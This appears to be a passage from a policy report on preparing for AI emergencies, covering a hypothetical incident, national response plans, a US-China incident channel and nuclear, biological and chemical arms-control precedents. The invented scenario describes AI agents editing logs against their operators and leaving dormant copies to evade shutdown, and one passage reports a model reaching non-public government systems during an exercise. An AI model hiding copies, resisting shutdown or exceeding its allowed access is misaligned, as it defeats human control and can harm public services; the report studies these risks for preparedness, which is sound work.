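| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying it computing power, joint action with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on compute |
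| 2 | Shutting down electricity and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent extinction | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and argues that the response should work even if both are unreliable. That is hard to accept for the hypothetical incident, because its two possible explanations call for different measures. The edited logs suggest an AI working against its operators, but a faulty program could also have overwritten them. An official who guessed wrong could disconnect a hospital unnecessarily or give the agents time to hide.

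Even if the official treats the incident as hostile and all three providers suspend the accounts by Saturday night, the agents may have left dormant copies elsewhere that would start again once the providers restored service. Gruetzemacher therefore treats removing the threat as a separate step that must come before anyone lifts the restrictions. Removal may take much longer than containment, and it is uncertain whether a government could shut down a capable system by order at all.

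By Sunday the hospital's booking system is offline and people are sharing rumours that the AI has taken over its equipment. The government has to tell the public what it knows and what patients should do, through a channel that is hard to fake with an AI-generated voice. The Irish and Singaporean governments also have to explain the same events. Chatham House recommends that allies jointly investigate and announce the cause, because competing accounts of where Covid-19 came from divided countries and fed conspiracy theories.

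Recovery begins with the services people need most. For a weekend's disruption, that may mean moving a hospital to a clean account, while a severe incident could require restoring food, medicine and electricity across a country. Gruetzemacher argues that stockpiles and backup systems also make containment more likely, because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the public can survive it. CNAS proposes that the government review the incident and learn from it once services are restored.

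### What governments have prepared

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a danger to monitor. Two months later, President Xi called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. The country's Emergency Response Law grades natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies as particularly major, major, relatively large or ordinary. Higher levels of government generally take charge of more serious emergencies.

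More detailed guidance for AI came in September 2025 from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, known as TC260. It defines ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and it applies the law's four phases to companies that offer generative AI:

1. In prevention and preparedness, a company invests in its ability to respond.
2. In monitoring and early warning, it watches what goes into and comes out of its models, preferably with automatic tools.
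3. In response and rescue, it acts quickly to deal with the incident.
4. In recovery and reconstruction, it assesses how well it responded.

This gives Chinese officials and companies a common procedure for AI, which many countries lack. However, Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. The guidance also relies heavily on the company that runs the service, so it may be of little use once a system has escaped that company's control.

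A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI comes closer to a plan for the worst case. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds safeguards and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

CNAS found in November 2025 that the US government needed to get better at noticing new dangers, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had started on all three, but it did not settle who would have the authority to do much of the work. CNAS asked for contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, regular exercises with companies, and an update of the government's cyber-incident playbooks with help from AI experts. The classified tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 should help officials notice new hacking abilities, but they do not determine who would run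 the response to an escaped model.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises that included elements of a loss of control. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the exercises exposed a gap in understanding of what such an event could involve. Closing this gap would cost little, and officials who had never considered the problem would probably spend many hours of a real emergency learning about it.

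Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers strong general powers. They can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting electricity or communications. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. An AI incident could qualify, but ministers would still have to work out what to order. The government's 2023 National Risk Register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden event with a worst-case scenario to plan for.

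The EU can bring its members' leaders and officials together through its Integrated Political Crisis Response, as it did in the Covid-19 pandemic. In June 2025 it also updated its plan for large cyberattacks, which would cover part of an incident like the invented one. National governments keep most of the powers to act, but the EU has an unusual source of early warning. Under its Code of Practice, AI companies define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might pass the highest level, which gives the authorities time to prepare.

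### The American-Chinese incident channel

An AI that spreads between countries could also start a conflict between their governments. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

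The U.S. and Chinese governments have not publicly defined which incidents would trigger the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that their statements also leave out who would staff it and what should happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed what the November talks had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report.

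It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models. After the meeting he praised the leaders' agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention a separate session on AI incidents there. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December.

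Reporting an incident would be awkward even with clear rules. A government that tells its rival about an escaped model reveals what its companies can build and how badly they control it. It is most likely to report the incident when it fears that the rival will discover it anyway and mistake it for an attack. If the fictional agents had rented computers in Shanghai instead of Singapore, Washington would have had a strong reason to call Beijing first.

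A channel between two countries also leaves out everyone else. A warning sent to Beijing would not have helped Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI disclosed the incident, as EconoTimes reported, and found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

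### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Commentators have compared the AI channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one important message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline reduced the delay to minutes. It was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone line because written messages reduced the risk of mishearing and gave leaders time to think.

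During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, since Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken them for the start of an attack. Governments could send similar messages about a suspicious AI incident so that others don't mistake it for an attack.

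But the United States and the Soviet Union had not specified when to use the hotline. They did so in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems. The US and China have not published a similar list for their channel.

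Johnson could explain the aircraft because his own forces were flying them. In an AI incident, a company would probably know more than its government, and perhaps neither would know what the system would do next. The channel therefore needs engineers at each end to exchange technical details, such as the addresses of infected computers, as well as diplomats to reassure each other.

A crisis link is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum may help, but governments will be most tempted to ignore an AI channel when relations are bad, which is also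 when it will be most valuable.

### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House argues that governments should also draft international agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. A disaster might create the political will for strict rules, but diplomats who had to draft them from scratch could miss the chance. Under this proposal, states would settle an agreement's scope, main duties, wording and approach to enforcement in advance. They would leave the most contentious questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until they were ready to bring it into force. The text would be divided into separate parts so that governments could choose the ones that fitted the crisis.

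Chatham House's main precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. American officials had a draft ready years before enough countries would accept it. This supports drafting an agreement early and waiting until countries will accept it, but Kigali followed years of negotiation rather than a sudden disaster. It also amended a treaty that already had members, meetings and a fund, whereas AI has no comparable treaty.

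The Chernobyl nuclear accident offers a closer parallel. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on what countries should tell each other after a release of radioactive material. Few governments paid much attention until the reactor exploded in April 1986. Diplomats then drew on them to write a treaty on early notification. They adopted it in September, and it entered into force in October. A similar text for AI incidents could be short, and China and the United States have already accepted the basic idea.

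Governments would find limits on AI development much harder to draft in advance. Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in 2025, but no government has agreed to its main duties, which Chatham House considers essential. Its limits on compute would also need regular revision as algorithms improved. An old draft could even do harm if governments adopted it in a hurry because it was available. Chatham House therefore wants a mechanism for amendments, and suggests smaller measures that need no treaty, such as extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial market shocks caused by AI.

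### Does planning make people careless?

The sociologist Lee Clarke called some official plans "fantasy documents" in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, because they reassure people about disasters that nobody knows how to manage. One of his cases was the plan for oil spills in Alaska, under which a response crew was supposed to reach a spill within about five hours. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the crew took more than twice as long. A plan for an AI emergency could easily become a fantasy document too, since no government has tried to contain a highly capable system that resists.

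False confidence can cancel out a plan's benefits. Suppose a plan would cut the damage from an incident by 10 percent, but people who trust it take risks that make an incident 20 percent more likely. Expected damage then rises by 8 percent. Supporters of planning can reply that realistic exercises tend to reduce confidence, as those run by the Institute for Security and Technology seem to have done. They can also reply that developers have less reason to relax if the plan allows the government to suspend their operations. Both replies depend on governments running difficult exercises and acting on the results, not just publishing a plan.

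Planning may also take effort away from prevention. Money is a minor problem, but few people understand frontier models well enough to do either job. If the EU's small team of evaluators each spent two weeks a year on emergency exercises, the team would lose about 4 percent of its working time. Much of the work of preparing for an emergency would also help prevention. Somani and colleagues recommend protecting model weights, improving tests for dangerous behaviour and giving employees a safe way to report problems, all of which could stop an incident as well as help contain one.

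The political drawback may be larger. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is "politically tractable", unlike a pause in AI development. A government could choose preparation for the same reason, then use its plans as an excuse to avoid limits that would annoy companies or voters. But refusing to plan would not make those limits more popular, and a government without a plan would still face the emergency. The excuse would be most dangerous if developers were close to building a system that could hide its copies better than officials could find them. The weekend in the invented incident would then end very differently, and only a decision months earlier not to build the system would have helped.

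## Have treaties restrained nuclear weapons?

Whether governments would keep a promise not to build superintelligence depends partly on how well they have kept similar promises, and nuclear weapons provide the longest record. Advocates of AI limits often cite this record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), for example, draws on nuclear inspections in its design for a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would stop large training runs by controlling AI chips. Governments have used treaties to try to abolish nuclear weapons, to limit the largest arsenals and, with the most success, to keep new countries from acquiring the weapons.

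### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed giving an international authority control of the world's uranium and a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. Its members did not trust inspections alone, because a government that ran its own plant could divert material to weapons at any time. If the authority alone could run such plants, anyone else who built one would be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave.

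President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added that violators should be punished swiftly and that no country could use its Security Council veto to prevent it. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the negotiations produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

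Each side had good reason to reject the other's proposed order of steps. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own research while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have had to destroy those bombs under the Soviet plan without knowing whether Stalin was building any.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, attributes the plan's failure to Cold War tensions, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. A fairer plan might also have failed, because in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

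### The bargain of 1968

Governments then pursued the less ambitious goal of stopping nuclear weapons from spreading. In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling on countries with nuclear weapons not to hand them over and on others not to acquire them. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, most observers at the time expected the number of nuclear-armed countries to rise steeply. American and Soviet diplomats turned the idea into the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the two superpowers could agree because each was by then vulnerable to the other and both would gain from preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

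The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire the weapons and accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from more advanced countries.

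The NPT entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The superintelligence treaty copies this clause but requires a longer notice period.

### How inspectors check it

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begin with a declaration. Each state without nuclear weapons lists its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and gives the agency their designs. The operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. At regular intervals they measure what they have and calculate the "material unaccounted for":

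opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and finds 88 kg at the end, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Inspectors check the plant's records and take their own measurements. They also install cameras and put seals on containers so they don't have to measure everything again on each visit.

The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations and about 90 percent for a bomb. The agency aims to notice a loss within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon.

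Accounting works well at an ordinary power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, but it is less reliable at a plant that handles powders and liquids. If such a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there depend much more on cameras and on being present. Accounting also cannot reveal a plant that a government never declared, because it shows only whether declared material is missing.

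### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* counts nine today. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the original four. South Africa built bombs and later dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory.

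This is a much better outcome than Kennedy feared, but the difference does not measure what the treaty achieved. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and described what might happen if governments did nothing. Some countries that could have built a bomb might have decided against it even without the treaty, because the weapons were expensive and would have made them targets.

### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

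Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its declared reactors. During the 1980s it secretly built equipment for enriching uranium, some of it in buildings that inspectors walked past. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, it also planned to take uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb before the agency could react. Inspectors discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave them far wider powers.

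The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a separate, voluntary agreement. States that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but a state that intends to cheat can refuse it. Better inspections also help only if governments listen to the inspectors. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

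North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, but chemical analysis suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspicious sites, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. After that deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it had to give only the one day of notice that was left. It tested a bomb in 2006 and now has about 50, by outside estimates.

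According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank), North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the treaty, and no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is true, but it makes the treaty look slightly more effective than it was. In the 1990s, before North Korea withdrew, American intelligence thought it might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Inspectors discovered that North Korea had made a false declaration, but other governments were unwilling to take the steps needed to stop the programme.

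South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, while it was outside the NPT. It dismantled them before joining in 1991 and admitted their existence in 1993. It disarmed because the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, and the white government was preparing to give up power, not because of the treaty. But the treaty gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed. Inspectors went through years of enrichment records to check that the declared uranium matched what the plants could have produced.

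### Iran since 2025

Iran never left the treaty. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation, and the Council imposed sanctions. A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions in exchange for strict limits on enrichment, but the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018 and Iran gradually exceeded the limits. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

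That month the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in soon afterwards. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants. According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then, and a new war began on 28 February 2026, in which attackers again hit nuclear facilities.

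In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents reached an interim deal for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, as Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026) reported in *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections were "going to happen", though Iran's foreign ministry had just denied that inspectors would visit the bombed sites, and the inspectors did not get in.

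On 9 September the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report on Iran in twenty years. Russia and China voted against it, and *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Today, 2026) described Council action as unlikely because both countries have a veto. Iran's president said his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that by 19 November Iran had still not said what happened to the uranium, and that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

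Inspectors could estimate Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram before the bombing, but now nobody outside Iran can say where it is. The strikes probably delayed any attempt to build a bomb, but they ended the inspections that would have given warning of such an attempt. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty permits attacks on AI facilities, which carry the same danger because a government would be unlikely to welcome inspectors just after its data centres had been bombed.

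A dispute over Iran also dominated the NPT's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The United States insisted that the final document include the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and Iran refused. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president abandoned the document on 22 May for lack of consensus. The five recognised nuclear powers could agree on little else, but they had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the document.

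*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that three review conferences in a row have now failed, for the first time. The next one is due in 2031. The failure does not change any country's legal obligations, but it adds to the complaint of many non-nuclear countries that the nuclear powers are not keeping their side of the bargain. It is less clear that this resentment leads countries to build bombs. *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (Scheinman, 2021) finds little evidence that progress on disarmament produces specific gains in non-proliferation.

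### Limits on the American and Russian arsenals

Washington and Moscow also limited their own weapons through a series of agreements that began in 1972. These were the most important:

| Agreement | In force | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km |
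| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side |

The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Treaties account for only part of this decline. The end of the Cold War also contributed, and in 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty.

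New START allowed 18 on-site inspections and required two data exchanges a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* The inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. Even so, the US State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. American intelligence could judge this from a distance partly because missile silos, submarines and bombers are hard to hide from satellites.

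New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits informally for another year, but the United States did not formally reply, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials said future arms control should cover China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part at this stage, saying the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. At the review conference that spring, Russia and China were still urging the United States to accept the offer.

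New START limited deployed weapons but did not require the United States or Russia to destroy the warheads they had in storage. Both can therefore expand their deployed arsenals quickly, so a treaty of this kind depends on its members continuing to want it. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that each country could almost double its deployed arsenal, though it thinks this very unlikely. The United States could load weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and put another 400 to 500 warheads on its submarines over many months.

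### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

The NPT's record might look good simply because countries that did not want nuclear weapons were more willing to join. If 90 out of 100 countries had no interest in a bomb and joined, while the other ten stayed out and built one, every member would have kept its promise even though the treaty had changed nothing.

Countries with less reason or ability to build nuclear weapons do seem more likely to join treaties against them. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 countries eligible to join treaties that create regional zones free of nuclear weapons. Countries that were involved in military conflicts or had the resources for a nuclear programme were less likely to ratify.

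Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year from its circumstances, then matched members with similar non-members. A fair comparison might pair a member with a non-member that had equally hostile neighbours and equally advanced industry. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they estimated a 6.65 percent chance that a non-member would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had found less proliferation among members, while seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

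The matching cannot fully solve the problem because it relies on what researchers can observe, and leaders who secretly want a bomb have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference in intentions would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still exaggerate the treaty's effect. There have also been few nuclear programmes, and historians disagree about when some of them began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the findings. CSIS concludes that statistics may never settle the question. The sixfold difference is good evidence that the treaty helped, but not a reliable measure of how much.

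A rival explanation is that American power has done the most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argued in a 2014 article that since the late 1970s, when Congress made some sanctions automatic, the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from seeking the bomb. In his view, sanctions look ineffective because they fall on the countries that had the least to lose and therefore ignored the threat. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which is partly why they could do without a bomb.

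The treaty could fall short without such pressure. Taiwan, for example, ratified the NPT in 1970 but kept working towards a bomb until the United States made it close the programme in 1988. The United States also used its influence to get South Korea to ratify the treaty in 1975 and end a weapons project. The superpowers sometimes worked together. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted South Africa preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington, which pressed South Africa to abandon it.

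The treaty and American power probably reinforced each other. Inspections gave powerful countries evidence to act on, and those countries could win support for sanctions more easily when a government had broken a promise. But if restraint depended mainly on American power, a treaty on AI between the United States and China is less likely to work, because no stronger country protects either of them or could easily punish them for cheating.

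### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

The NPT left its most powerful members with their weapons. A treaty against superintelligence would have to restrain the United States and China first, because they are closest to building it. Its nearest precedents are therefore the Baruch Plan, which failed, and the American and Russian limits on their nuclear arsenals, which left both sides with thousands of warheads. The NPT would be a better guide if the United States and China had already stopped trying to build superintelligence and wanted to keep everyone else from starting.

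By 1968 nobody doubted what nuclear weapons could do, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet and governments disagree about whether it would be catastrophic. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would look like. But it may be easier to agree not to build something that nobody has yet. The Soviet Union feared that it would have to disarm while the United States kept the bomb. China would not face the same problem with superintelligence, though it might still object to a freeze that preserved an American lead in chips and models.

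Nuclear material is also easier to track than software. Removing plutonium from a store leaves less of it there, but copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Advanced AI chips are more like enriched uranium, since they are scarce physical objects that few companies can make.

The NPT can allow nuclear power while banning bombs because the two normally need uranium at very different levels of enrichment. The separation is imperfect, and Iran has used the same kind of equipment to go from the level needed for power towards the level needed for bombs. It is much harder to draw such a line for general-purpose AI, because the skills that let a model repair software also help it attack software. The NPT could also offer countries reactors and technical help for joining, whereas a strict limit on AI would withhold much of what they want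 from the technology.

Private ownership also makes AI harder to limit by treaty. From 1946, the US government owned all the country's nuclear bomb material by law, so its negotiators knew what they were offering to limit. Companies own today's frontier AI models, so a government would have to control those companies before it could promise another country any limits.

Governments may also have less time to respond to cheating on AI. Fourteen years passed between the discovery of North Korea's false declaration and its first nuclear test, and diplomats used part of that time to freeze its plutonium production. AI developers may be only months apart. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, notes that Soviet spies penetrated wartime security at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, and he expects leaks to keep rival AI projects similarly close. An AI inspectorate that found a secret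 project might have only weeks to persuade governments to act.

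## What other treaties on dangerous technologies achieved

Nuclear weapons are a hard test for treaties because the countries that have them believe they need them to survive. Governments have agreed to ban some other technologies for everyone, including the great powers, which is closer to what a treaty against superintelligence would do. The bans on ozone-depleting chemicals and blinding lasers have held well. The ban on chemical weapons got rid of large arsenals but did not end poison attacks, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons on a huge scale.

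### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbade the use of germs and poison gas in war, but countries could still make and store them. In August 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty against possessing biological weapons, which it thought governments would give up more readily than chemical ones. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries, partly because his advisers considered germs slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a nuclear power. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It now has 189 members, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

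The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, making or keeping germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective purpose. Because the ban is defined by purpose, not by a list of organisms, it covers pathogens that nobody could have engineered at the time. But purpose is hard to verify, since the same fermentation tank can make a vaccine or a weapon. The convention created no inspectorate to check. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

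The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. From the mid-1970s it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines, and the programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists believed them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

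Some former Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have shown them they were wrong, so the lack of inspections may have helped cause the Soviet cheating as well as hide it.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and laboratory visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that visits would fail to catch cheats and would expose its defensive research and drug companies' trade secrets.

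The American objection had some force. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, but a single bacterium that divides every hour can, with enough food and space, become more than a trillion in 40 hours. Counting stocks of bacteria is therefore almost useless, and inspectors would have to judge a laboratory's purpose from its equipment, records and staff. They would probably miss a dozen people working in a hospital basement. But Biopreparat had industrial tanks and thousands of employees, and regular visits would at least have made it much harder to run.

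In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification as one of seven subjects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the August 2026 session made progress on a body to review new science. Delegates still disagreed over controls on transferring biological materials and know-how, and they had only five days of negotiation left. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of the group on 7 December that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times. The previous attempt to strengthen the convention failed in 2001, and the group's recommendations are due at a review conference in 2027.

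Guterres also credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, though nobody can test this directly. No government now openly defends having biological weapons, which suggests that the ban made them disreputable. But many armies had already concluded that the weapons were not much use.

### Chemical weapons: inspectors and a veto

Armies had used chemical weapons far more than biological ones, and gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The Soviet Union and its allies proposed a complete ban in 1972, but Moscow refused until 1987 to let foreign inspectors visit sites they suspected. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in Halabja. Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, as the Cold War ended, and it entered into force in April 1997.

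The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, from nerve agents with almost no civilian use to substances that ordinary factories make in bulk. Members declare what they have, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction of weapons and visit a selection of civilian plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, which the OPCW's council can stop only by a three-quarters vote. No member has asked for one, perhaps because a government that found nothing would be embarrassed and could expect a challenge in return.

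The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only treaty that has eliminated a whole class of declared weapons under international inspection. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Destruction ran late because people living near the weapons objected to burning them and safer methods took longer. Cheating had little to do with the delay.

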